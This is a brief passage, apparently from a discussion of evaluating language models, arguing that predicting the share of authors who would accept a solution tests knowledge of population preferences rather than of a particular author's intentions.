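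Asking a model to predict the share of authors who would accept a solution tests whether it knows what similar authors want, rather than what a particular author wants. A model can predict the share perfectly by knowing how common each preference is, without learning anything about the particular author. A share of 60%, like a single round of reviews, also can't distinguish authors with firm but differing preferences from authors who would each waver, and only the first group has intentions to infer.
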